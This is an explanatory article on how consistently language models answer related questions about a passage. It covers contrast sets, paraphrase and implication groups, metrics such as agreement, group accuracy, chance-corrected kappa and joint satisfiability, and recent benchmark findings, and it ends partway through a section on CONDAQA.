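# Answer consistency across related questions in language models, and joint training on question groups

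## What it means for answers about one passage to be consistent

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it is often used to answer questions about a passage. Its answers to several related questions are consistent if they can all be true together. Researchers usually grade the answers one at a time and call the share that are right the model's accuracy, which does not measure consistency.

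*Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021) uses an example passage from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia text. The passage describes the plant genera Marsilea, which has about 65 species of aquatic ferns, and Brabejum, whose only species is a large evergreen tree. The answer to which genus has more species is Marsilea, and changing "more" to "less" in the question changes the answer to Brabejum.

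Suppose a model answers "Marsilea" both times. It gets one of the two questions right, but a score of 50% understates the problem. The answers contradict each other whatever the passage says, because a genus cannot have both more and fewer species than another. The correct answer is also suspect, because the model gave the same answer when the question was reversed, so it probably did not reach "Marsilea" by comparing 65 with 1. It may pick whichever genus comes first in the question. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, reuse the pair and mention another possibility, that the model has merely learned to associate the word "Marsilea" with the word "more".

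The two questions form a question group, a set of related questions whose correct answers constrain one another. (Some papers use the term "bundle", "contrast set" or "cohort".) Which answers contradict one another depends on how the questions in the group are related.

### Same meaning, opposite meaning, implication

The simplest relation is paraphrase. If two questions mean the same thing, they should get the same answer, and a group made only of such questions is a paraphrase set. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave models sentences to complete, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC gives contradictory answers. However, different answers can both be true. Someone's birthplace can be given as a city or as the country it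 is in, and Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece. Elazar and colleagues left relations like "shares a border with" out of their consistency score for that reason.

The Marsilea questions are a contrast pair, two minimally different items whose correct answers usually differ. A model that gives both questions the same answer is being inconsistent. On most contrast pairs, a checker that counted matching answers as consistent would accept inconsistent answers and reject correct ones.

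Implication is a looser relation than either. If the answer to "What colour is the rose?" is "red", then the answer to "Is the rose red?" has to be "yes". *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) gives this example and describes rules for generating such follow-up questions automatically. For questions about photographs, the rules cover three kinds of implication. Once a model has identified a room as a bathroom, it should say yes to "Is this a bathroom?" (an equivalent statement), yes to "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" (a necessary condition) and no to "Is this a kitchen?" (an excluded alternative). Some implications hold in only one direction. "One bird" implies that there are birds, but "yes, there are birds" doesn't specify how many.

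For text, Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Kublai Khan's eldest son Zhenjin, who died in 1285, before Kublai. A model from 2018 correctly gave 1285 as the year of Zhenjin's death, but answered "Kublai" when asked "Who died in 1285?" To check that the answers to their rule-generated follow-up questions really followed from the original answers, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people an original question and its answer, hid the passage, and had them answer the follow-up. On the text questions, people attempted 95% of the follow-ups and got 97% of those right. They attempted only 4% of the control questions, which were about the same passages but did not follow from the first answer.

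*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists further relations, including symmetry (swapping two inputs should leave the output unchanged) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z).

### Shortcuts, and why single questions stopped being enough

Researchers turned to question groups because models were answering single questions correctly for the wrong reasons. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite examples from VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, and "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began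 "What sport is". Neither rule requires the photograph. A model that relies on such a rule is less likely to also get an implied question right, because the rule that produced the first answer may not produce the second.

A year later Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, traced the problem to the habits of the annotators who build datasets. In DROP, a reading dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, the most frequent answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events typically follow the order in the paragraph. Since the training and test questions come from the same process, a model that has learned these patterns passes the test.

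Contrast sets were designed to expose reliance on surface cues. To build one, an expert makes small edits to a test item that keep those cues but typically change the correct answer, without consulting any model. When the answer changes, a rule that depends on the cues still gives the old one and is wrong. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every item correctly. Linguists have long used the same idea in "minimal pairs", two words that differ by one sound and in meaning, to show that the sound matters.

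Models of the time did much worse on the edited questions. On DROP, MTMSN, a question-answering model built on BERT-large, fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on F1, a score that gives credit for partly matching answers, and it got everything right in only 39.0% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their ten datasets and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points. Their largest loss was on Quoref, a dataset about what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, where the model they tested lost 15.1 points. The edited questions being harder may therefore explain some of the model's drop on Quoref, but hardly all of it. Gardner and colleagues also acknowledge that failing a contrast set shows that a model's rule is wrong near that item, while passing shows only that these particular edits did not expose a fault.

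Models developed since 2020 can still use shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy from the answer options alone on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images with ten options each. As the paper acknowledges, this does not prove that a model takes the shortcut when it can see the question. Success without the question can also involve more than a shallow shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined the written reasoning of newer models that saw only the options and found them inferring what the missing question must have been. Still, the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that language models frequently skip the intermediate steps of a problem by associating its subject directly with the final answer.

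### Changing the question or changing the passage

In the Marsilea pair, the passage stays the same and the question changes. Gardner and colleagues did the same with BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. One of its passages says that the White House has been the residence of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The answer to the original question, "Does the president live in the White House?", is yes, and the answer to the new question, "Did George Washington live in the White House?", is no.

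The other design keeps the question and rewrites the passage. In one Quoref item, the secret agent Matt Helm, armed with spy gadgets, sets out to stop the villain Tung-Tze. The edit adds a few words so that the gadgets belong to Tung-Tze, which changes the correct answer to "Who is armed with spy gadgets?" from Matt Helm to Tung-Tze.

The two designs detect different faults. A model could answer both Marsilea questions correctly from a general memory of botany, without using the passage. Rewriting the passage so that Brabejum had the 65 species would expose that, but no change to the question would. Changing "more" to "less" is the direct way to test whether the model takes the question's wording into account.

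*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) introduced a dataset built on passage edits. Each question concerns the implications of a negated statement, and people answered it for four versions of the passage: the original, one that paraphrases the negation without changing the meaning ("not homogeneous" becomes "heterogeneous"), one that changes what the negation applies to, and one that removes the negation. Changing what the negation applies to altered the answer to 70.6% of the questions, and removing the negation altered 77.7%. Each group of questions therefore tests both whether a model keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same and whether it changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one.

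The best model Ravichander and colleagues tested, a 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA-v2 trained on the dataset, was much better at keeping an answer than at changing one when the passage was edited. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it stayed right on 91.03% when an edit to what was negated left the answer unchanged, but on only 63.23% when the edit changed the answer. A test made only of paraphrases would have missed most of this weakness. The researchers also trained a 770-million-parameter version on the questions without any passages. It reached 52.32% accuracy but was right on all four versions for only 11.80% of the questions, compared with 81.58% for people.

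### What ordinary training does with two related questions

To see why a model might treat "more" and "less" alike, it helps to know how it arrives at an answer. The model that Dua and colleagues trained, T5-large, writes its answer piece by piece and assigns each piece a probability, given the passage, the question and the pieces so far. Multiplying these gives a score for the whole answer, ψ(q, a), where q stands for the question together with its passage and a for the answer. Maximum likelihood training, the usual supervised method, adjusts the model to raise this quantity for each training question and its correct answer:

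log p(a | q) = log [ ψ(q, a) / Σ_c ψ(q, c) ]

The denominator sums over every possible answer c to that one question, so training raises the correct answer's probability relative to the other answers to the same question. The total has a separate term for each question. One term contains the probability of "Marsilea" given the "more" question, another contains the probability of "Brabejum" given the "less" question, and no term contains both questions.

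A model that answered every question correctly would still score best on this objective, and if both questions are in the training data, a model that answers "Marsilea" to both is penalized for the second. But the two questions will probably appear far apart in training, and nothing marks them as a pair in which a single word decides the answer. Dua and colleagues describe the result as "a weak and indirect signal" about how the two are related. Training on the first question may even make "Marsilea" a likelier answer to any question about the passage, which would make the model more likely to get the second one wrong.

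Dua and colleagues looked for this in the comparison questions of HotpotQA. They divided the probability of the correct answer given its own question by the sum of that probability and the probability of the same answer given the opposite question. A model that gives "Marsilea" a probability of 0.9 in both cases scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5, which means the change of wording made no difference. With maximum likelihood training on the original questions alone, the two probabilities were roughly equal. Adding the opposite questions as ordinary training examples widened the gap somewhat, so part of the problem was missing data and not the treatment of questions as independent. Contrastive estimation, a loss that raises the score of a correct question-answer pair relative to the other pairs in its group, widened the gap further. It is one form of joint training, in which the loss or reward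 depends on the model's outputs for several questions of a group at once.

### Two meanings of "consistency", and a third thing with a similar name

With two questions and two possible answers there are four outcomes.

| "More species" | "Less species" | Questions right | Answers fit together | Whole group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsilea | Brabejum | 2 of 2 | yes | yes |
| Marsilea | Marsilea | 1 of 2 | no | no |
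| Brabejum | Brabejum | 1 of 2 | no | no |
| Brabejum | Marsilea | 0 of 2 | yes | no |

In the last row, both of the model's answers are wrong but fit together, as they would if the model had swapped the two genera. A group in which the answers fit one another but are all wrong is called a shared error. Whether such a model is "consistent" depends on whether the word means agreement or group accuracy. Agreement is the degree to which the answers within a group fit one another, right or wrong. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which every answer is correct.

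Papers use "consistency" for both agreement and group accuracy. Elazar et al. mean agreement, and state that it does not require correct answers. Their baseline, which always gives the most common answer for a type of fact, is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. They report a separate score for facts that a model gets right in every wording. Gardner et al., Ravichander et al. and Dua et al. all mean group accuracy. Ribeiro et al. use a variant that measures how often a model gets the implied question right, given that it answered the original question correctly. Johnson and Marasović call the term overloaded, and Novikova et al. found no commonly accepted definition.

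Some more recent studies, such as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues' *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), report both the share of paraphrase sets with conflicting results and the share in which every wording gets a correct answer. For factual questions, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues first label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and then check whether those labels conflict, so a model that gives two different wrong answers to the same question counts as consistent.

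"Self-consistency" refers to agreement between repeated attempts at a single wording of a question, rather than between answers to related questions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to get a better answer to one question. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, and the method selects the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method doesn't compare answers across questions, so forty attempts at the "more" question and forty at the "less" question could each produce a majority for "Marsilea".

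## What consistency scores measure, and how agreement can rise without accuracy

When every group is a pair of questions and each question has only two possible answers, any two of accuracy, agreement and group accuracy determine the third. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for pairs of prompts that differ in wording but have the same correct answer. The same arithmetic applies to contrast pairs.

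Let R be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, D the share in which both are wrong, and U the share in which exactly one is right. Every pair falls under one of these, so

R + D + U = 1

A pair counts fully towards accuracy if both answers are right, by half if one is, and not at all if neither is. Mean accuracy, A, is therefore

A = R + U/2

The two answers fit together when both are right or both are wrong:

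agreement = R + D = 1 − U

Putting 1 − agreement in place of U in the accuracy formula gives the group accuracy, which is R:

R = A − (1 − agreement)/2

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs of questions.

| | Both right (R) | One right (U) | Both wrong (D) | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 70% |
| Model Y | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

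Model X and Model Y each answer 150 of the 200 questions correctly. If training turned Model X into Model Y, its developers could truthfully report that agreement rose from 70% to 100% and group accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the total number of correct answers would not change. Of the 30 pairs on which Model X contradicted itself, 15 would gain a correct answer and 15 would lose one.

In general, the change in group accuracy equals the change in accuracy plus half the change in agreement. A 15-point gain in group accuracy can come from a 15-point rise in accuracy alone, a 30-point rise in agreement alone, or a mix of both. So a gain in group accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model understands its passages better.

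Model Y's errors are also harder to detect. Both models give 50 wrong answers, but 30 of Model X's are contradicted by a right answer to a related question, while none of Model Y's are. Real models also give wrong answers consistently. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that 60% of the wrong answers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave to financial questions had a consistency of at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

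Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Jiang and Zhai's main test gives a model a shuffled list of statements such as "James is in front of Andrew" and asks whether one person is in front of another. A second prompt reverses the wording of some statements ("Andrew is behind James"), which leaves the correct answer unchanged. When Jiang and Zhai disabled selected attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) in Qwen3-8B, agreement between the two answers rose from 81% to 93%. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original prompts and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewritten ones. By the formulas above, group accuracy stayed near 52%, while the share of pairs with two wrong answers grew from roughly 28% to 41%.

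Separate accuracy scores for each wording don't show whether a model's errors fall on the same items. If a model scores 75% on both wordings, its group accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on how much the errors overlap. GPT-5-mini had similar scores on the two versions of the ordering test, 70.0% and 72.0%, but it got exactly one answer right in 32.9% of the pairs.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters the same factual questions twice, once alone and once within a five-part query. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. To distinguish these two kinds of agreement in a single score, they also computed a signed score, which gives +1 for two right answers, −1 for two wrong ones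 and 0 for one of each. The average was negative for every model, so most of the agreement came from errors. But this average is R − D, which by the formulas above equals 2A − 1, so it is negative whenever mean accuracy is below 50% and adds no information beyond accuracy. Reporting R and D separately would show how much of the agreement is error.

### When two wrong answers fit together

The two answers to a contrast pair are consistent when they differ. A model that swaps the two plant genera gets both questions wrong, but its answers are consistent because both would be true if Brabejum had 65 species and Marsilea had one. With only two candidates per question, a model can get both wrong only by swapping the right answers, so its answers still differ. Comparing the two answers therefore can't distinguish two right answers (R) from two wrong ones (D), and a scorer needs the passage or an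 answer key.

A model that says "yes" to everything has 100% agreement on paraphrases of yes-or-no questions but 0% on contrast pairs, where one answer should be "yes" and the other "no". Zhang and colleagues' consistency score is highest when a model gives identical answers to all versions of a question, even though one of their ten types of variation negates the question, which changes the correct answer. A model that overlooked the negation would get a perfect score on that type. Zhang and colleagues do say that their results on negation need a separate interpretation.

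The formula for agreement fails when one answer implies the other but not the reverse. Suppose a photograph shows one bird, and a model answers "two" to "How many birds are there?" and "yes" to "Are there any birds?" Only the second answer is right, so the pair belongs in U, even though the two answers are consistent.

It also fails when questions have more than two possible answers, because two wrong answers can then contradict each other. In that case, agreement is at most R + D, and A − (1 − agreement)/2 becomes a lower limit on group accuracy. A model can also become more consistent just by giving the same wrong answer where it used to give two different ones.

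### Correcting for chance agreement

A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will give matching answers to paraphrases whether or not it takes any notice of the question. Suppose it says "yes" to a share q of all prompts, and its answers to the two wordings are otherwise unrelated. Both answers will be "yes" with probability q² and both "no" with probability (1 − q)², so

chance agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

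This is 50% for a model that says "yes" half the time and 82% for one that says it 90% of the time. Jiang and Zhai subtract chance agreement from the observed figure and rescale the result so that perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the model that says "yes" 90% of the time, κ is 0 if it agrees with itself on 82% of pairs and 0.5 if it agrees on 91%.

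Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. When the ordering test used "left of" and "right of", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half. A model that answered "yes" at that rate to both wordings would reach about 66% agreement by chance. Qwen3.5-9B reached 75.3% agreement on "in front of" problems with eight people, but its κ averaged 0.00 over problems with 4 to 1,024 people.

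Yes-or-no contrast pairs need a different correction, because their answers are consistent only when one is "yes" and the other is "no". The chance of that is 2q(1 − q), where q is the model's rate of "yes" answers, or 18% for the model that says "yes" 90% of the time. A bias towards "yes" therefore raises chance consistency on paraphrases and lowers it on contrast pairs.

Correcting agreement for chance, as κ does, doesn't remove shared errors. If half the correct answers on a test are "yes", a model that gets every question wrong also answers "yes" half the time. Its agreement is 100% and its κ is 1. For a model that always gives the same answer, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

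The correction can also give an accurate model a low score on an unbalanced test. If 95% of the correct answers are "yes", a good model will answer "yes" about 95% of the time, and its chance agreement will be about 90%. Observed agreement of 95% then gives a κ just under 0.5, compared with 0.9 on a balanced test.

### Relative consistency

Chance also affects group accuracy, since a fairly accurate model will answer both questions correctly in many pairs even if its errors fall at random. To account for this, Johnson and Marasović proposed relative consistency, which compares the number of pairs a model got completely right with the number expected if the same total of right answers were scattered at random.

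Say there are n pairs, and the model gives a right answers out of 2n. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. There are C(2n, a) ways to arrange the right answers, and the number of arrangements with exactly c complete pairs is

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the complete pairs. These pairs contain 2c right answers, and the remaining a − 2c must each be in a different pair, because two in the same pair would make it complete. The second factor is the number of ways to choose the pairs that hold these remaining answers, and the third is the number of ways to choose which question in each of them is right. Relative consistency is the share of all arrangements that have c complete pairs or fewer.

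Take five pairs with eight of the ten answers right. There are C(10, 8) = 45 arrangements. Either the two errors fall in different pairs, which leaves three complete pairs, or they fall in the same pair, which leaves four:

- three complete pairs: C(5, 3) × C(2, 2) × 2² = 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 arrangements
- four complete pairs: C(5, 4) × C(1, 0) × 2⁰ = 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 arrangements

A model with three complete pairs scores 40/45, or 89%, and a model with four complete pairs scores 45/45, or 100%. The 89% is the lowest possible score for eight right answers, because the count includes ties.

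The measure distinguishes models better when a test has more pairs. Johnson and Marasović imagine a test of 100 pairs on which one model gets 130 answers right and completes 45 pairs, and another gets 150 right and completes 55. The second model's relative consistency is 37.1%, against 93.0% for the first. Random scattering would give about 42 complete pairs for 130 right answers and about 56 for 150, so the second model falls slightly short of chance. Johnson and Marasović would still prefer it for practical use. They intend the measure for comparing how strongly training methods create a tendency to answer whole pairs correctly.

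By the same calculation, Model X scores 98.8%, even though it contradicts itself on 30 of 100 pairs, and Model Y scores 100%. At a fixed accuracy, R − D is also fixed, so each additional complete pair comes with an additional pair in which both answers are wrong. Relative consistency is highest when all of a model's errors fall in pairs where both answers are wrong. It measures how errors are distributed, so a high score is not evidence that a model makes fewer errors.

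Johnson and Marasović's formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, which they acknowledge is untrue of real datasets. Suppose 50 of the 100 pairs contain only easy questions, which a model always gets right, and the other 50 contain only hard ones, which it guesses right half the time. It will average 150 right answers and 62.5 complete pairs. With 62 complete pairs, its relative consistency is above 99.9%, although it guesses each hard question independently. If each pair instead contained one easy and one hard question, the same model would complete only about 50 pairs and score close to 0%. Contrast sets may well resemble this second case, because an edited question can be harder than the original.

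*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides some evidence on how strongly right and wrong answers cluster. Miller computed the standard error of Anthropic models' test scores, a measure of the scores' uncertainty, once as if all questions were unrelated and once allowing for answers within a group to be right or wrong together. Without clustering, the two figures would be about the same. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the second was 3.05 times the first. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. So assuming equal difficulty is risky on some datasets. Clustering could come from shared difficulty or from a real tendency to answer related questions alike, and neither these ratios nor relative consistency can be used to distinguish the two.

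### Groups of more than two questions

A model can be partly right in more ways on a larger group of questions, and researchers score these partial results differently. The table shows how four measures score answers to six paraphrases of one yes-or-no question.

| Right answers | All correct | At least 5 of 6 | Pairwise agreement | Can all be true together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes | 100% | yes |
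| 5 | no | yes | 67% | no |
| 4 | no | no | 47% | no |
| 3 | no | no | 40% | no |
| 0 | no | no | 100% | yes |

Requiring every answer to be correct is the strictest rule, and it gets stricter as groups grow. A model that answers each question correctly with 90% probability, independently of the others, gets every answer right in 81% of pairs but only 53% of groups of six. All-correct scores from groups of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Johnson and Marasović give a formula for relative consistency in larger groups but generally advise against using it, partly because strong results on two questions can hide weak results on the rest.

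A threshold such as five of six allows an occasional error, and the choice of threshold can change which method scores higher. In *CC-LEARN*, Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) compared ways of training Qwen-2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct on sets of six questions that share a reasoning pattern but involve different facts. On HotpotQA, with a threshold of four correct answers, supervised training scored 46.8% and their reinforcement learning method scored 45.8%. With a threshold of five, the reinforcement learning method led by 29.0% to 27.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so neither result is good evidence that one method is better.

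Average pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs within a group that match. With five right answers and one wrong, 10 of the 15 pairs match. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses observed agreement of this sort to compare answers across 4 to 15 phrasings of each item. The measure needs no answer key and distinguishes one stray answer from an even split, but six identical wrong answers score as highly as six right ones.

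Declining to answer can also produce high agreement. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1 8B declined to attempt 95.9% of the original questions. Only 4.2% of its paraphrase sets had conflicting results, compared with 29.7% of GPT-4.1's, but it answered every wording correctly in just 0.3% of the sets, compared with 25.0% for GPT-4.1. Agreement is a particularly poor guide to accuracy among smaller models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases for models of up to 15 billion parameters, and of 0.79 for larger ones.

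Pairwise checks can also miss contradictions when the questions are not paraphrases, because three statements can contradict one another even though any two are compatible. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) gives an example of three such statements: if a couple walk hand in hand, then a couple is walking together; a couple is walking hand in hand; and no couple is walking together. The paper therefore counts a set as inconsistent if any two or more of its statements can't be true together.

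This test is called joint satisfiability. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) applied it to groups of about five queries that share a set of premises. For each query, a model says whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown. Its answers are translated into logic, and a program called a solver checks whether they and the premises can all be true together. Including the premises makes the test stricter than comparing the answers alone. The swapped Marsilea answers are consistent with each other, but they would fail this test because they contradict the numbers of species given in the passage.

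Answers can be jointly satisfiable and still include mistakes. A model that always answered "unknown" would never contradict itself, because that answer commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues also measure how many answers would have to change to remove a contradiction, which distinguishes a group with one bad answer from a group with several.

In their results for DeepSeek-R1, two methods with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in satisfiability. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each query gave 86% accuracy, and the answers were jointly satisfiable in 63% of groups. Having the model revise its answers when the solver found a contradiction gave 85% accuracy and 94% satisfiability. The share of groups answered entirely correctly could be much lower than 94%. If errors were independent at 85% accuracy, it would be about 44% for groups of five queries. Salla and colleagues report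 that the revisions did not work by making "unknown" more common, since its share stayed between 17% and 19%. But the revision method uses the same kind of solver check that produces the satisfiability score, so a large gain on that score is unsurprising.

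## How often current models contradict themselves

Measured contradiction rates range from under 1% to more than half of question groups, depending on the model, how the questions in a group are related, and how hard they are.

### Rewording the question

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and RACE, a set of English reading exams. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and every model chose from the same four options for all six wordings. Each model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, so random sampling could not change the answer.

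On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave exactly three different answers to 1.6–4.8% of the questions, and all four to fewer than 1%. These figures are historical, since all 34 models date from 2024 or earlier. They probably also understate how much wording affected the models that read the questions. Six models had almost identical accuracies, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, which is what a model would score by always choosing the same option number. A model that did this would raise the average agreement.

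Newer models' answers still depend on how a question is worded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested 18 to 21 models per benchmark, including GPT-5.4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. The median model was right in some wordings and wrong in others on 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 37% in MMLU. The share was 20% to 24% on two mathematics tests and on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

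On SimpleQA the figure was only 6%, because most models got most of the questions wrong in every wording. A mixed result requires both right and wrong answers to the same question, so very hard and very easy tests produce few of them. As with group accuracy, the number of wordings also matters, because an extra wording can turn a uniform result into a mixed one but never the reverse.

Averaging a model's accuracy over many wordings doesn't show how dependable it is. Suppose a model answers a share A of a question's possible wordings correctly. For k wordings chosen at random,

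chance that all k succeed = A^k

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − A)^k

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering each wording of every question correctly (A = 0.5), while another always answers half the questions correctly (A = 1) and always gets the rest wrong (A = 0). Both average 50% accuracy. With five wordings per question, the first model gets all five right on about 3% of questions and at least one right on about 97%. For the second model, both figures are 50%.

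Real models also differ in this way, but less sharply. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy over wordings. GPT-5.4-mini led by 9.6 points on getting all five wordings right but trailed by 6.8 points on getting at least one right. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points, and the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of the pairs.

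In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes-or-no questions by substituting synonyms or antonyms, or by adding mild or strong requests for agreement, such as "right?" at the end. Adding these requests made many open and commercial models more likely to answer "yes", and substituting antonyms made their answers particularly inconsistent.

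### Questions linked by logic

The effect of antonyms suggests that models have more difficulty with changes to a question's logic than with changes to its style. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested this with 350 groups of five questions. One base question says that if it is raining then the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The second version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The third asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The fourth asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the correct answer. The fifth changes only the style, asking whether the ground "is made wet".

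The table shows accuracy on the base questions and group accuracy over all five. Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026.

| Model | Base accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
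| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly in 98.7% of cases. The figure was 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive. The gap of nearly 39 points between its base accuracy (98.9%) and its group accuracy therefore comes largely from reformulations that are harder than the base question, though the model does contradict itself in these groups. Gu and Chen report no human scores, so the benchmark doesn't show how many people would get the same stacked negations wrong.

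Models can also contradict themselves across a set of simple comparisons. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare the dates of every pair among 20 items, in both orders, for a total of 380 questions. They arranged the items in a single order that fitted most of the answers and counted the answers that conflicted with it. This requires no answer key. Their inconsistency score divides the count by 190, the largest number of answers that could need reversing.

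On a set of ancient items, the inconsistency rate was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 14.7% for o4-mini, which had 28 answers out of order. On recent items, the same models had rates between 1% and 4%. A plausible reason is that the models know recent dates better, since a model that knows every date can't produce a cycle. Smaller models were far less consistent, with Qwen2-7B at 56% on the ancient set.

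For a family tree of 11 people, Lin and colleagues also report "inconsistency" of 2.0% for o4-mini, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for Llama-3-8B. The prompt gives enough facts to determine every relationship, and the score is the share of answers that conflict with the true tree. As the paper defines it, this is an ordinary error rate, so it doesn't measure whether the wrong answers contradicted one another.

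### Repairing contradictions as the model answers

The multi-query benchmark of Salla and colleagues, described above, contains 390 "case files" on subjects such as scheduling and access control. In one example, a model answers that two meetings may overlap and later answers that every overlap stays within Room 1's capacity, although the premises imply that this overlap would exceed it. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each query separately, 80% of its answers were correct, and in 56% of groups its answers were jointly satisfiable with the premises. The other 44% include groups in which a single answer contradicts the premises, so the share with contradictions between answers may be smaller.

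Salla and colleagues' repair method works while the model is answering:

1. The model answers a query and translates its answer into a logical statement. "Unknown" produces no statement.
2. A solver checks whether the new statement can be true together with the premises and the earlier answers.
3. If it can't, the solver picks out a set of answers that conflict.
4. The model sees the conflict and proposes a revision. The system accepts it only if the solver finds no contradiction, and prefers revisions that withdraw the fewest earlier answers.
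5. After two failed attempts, the system drops the conflicting statement and records "unknown".

This method brought DeepSeek-R1 to the 94% satisfiability and 85% accuracy mentioned earlier. The four other models that took the full set of tests, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B, gained 37 to 42 points in satisfiability and 4 or 5 in accuracy. Answering took about one and a half times as long.

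Most of the gain in agreement thus came without a matching gain in accuracy. A solver can detect that two answers conflict, but repair can remove the conflict by answering "unknown" instead of finding the right answer. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 84%, almost as high as repair did, but raised satisfiability only to 60%. Checking answers without the repair step gave 82% accuracy and 88% satisfiability.

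The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. A second table in the paper gives DeepSeek-R1 a starting accuracy of 68% and satisfiability of 62%, rather than 80% and 56%. In a manual check of sampled cases, the translation into logic was right about 93% of the time, so translation errors explain some of the contradictions the solver finds or misses.

### Changing the passage

CONDAQA, the dataset of edited negations described earlier, has 14,182 question-answer pairs. People wrote the edits by hand, and a typical edit is small. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and an automobile. The edited version lists the guitar among the things destroyed, which changes the answer to whether he could use his guitar after the fire.

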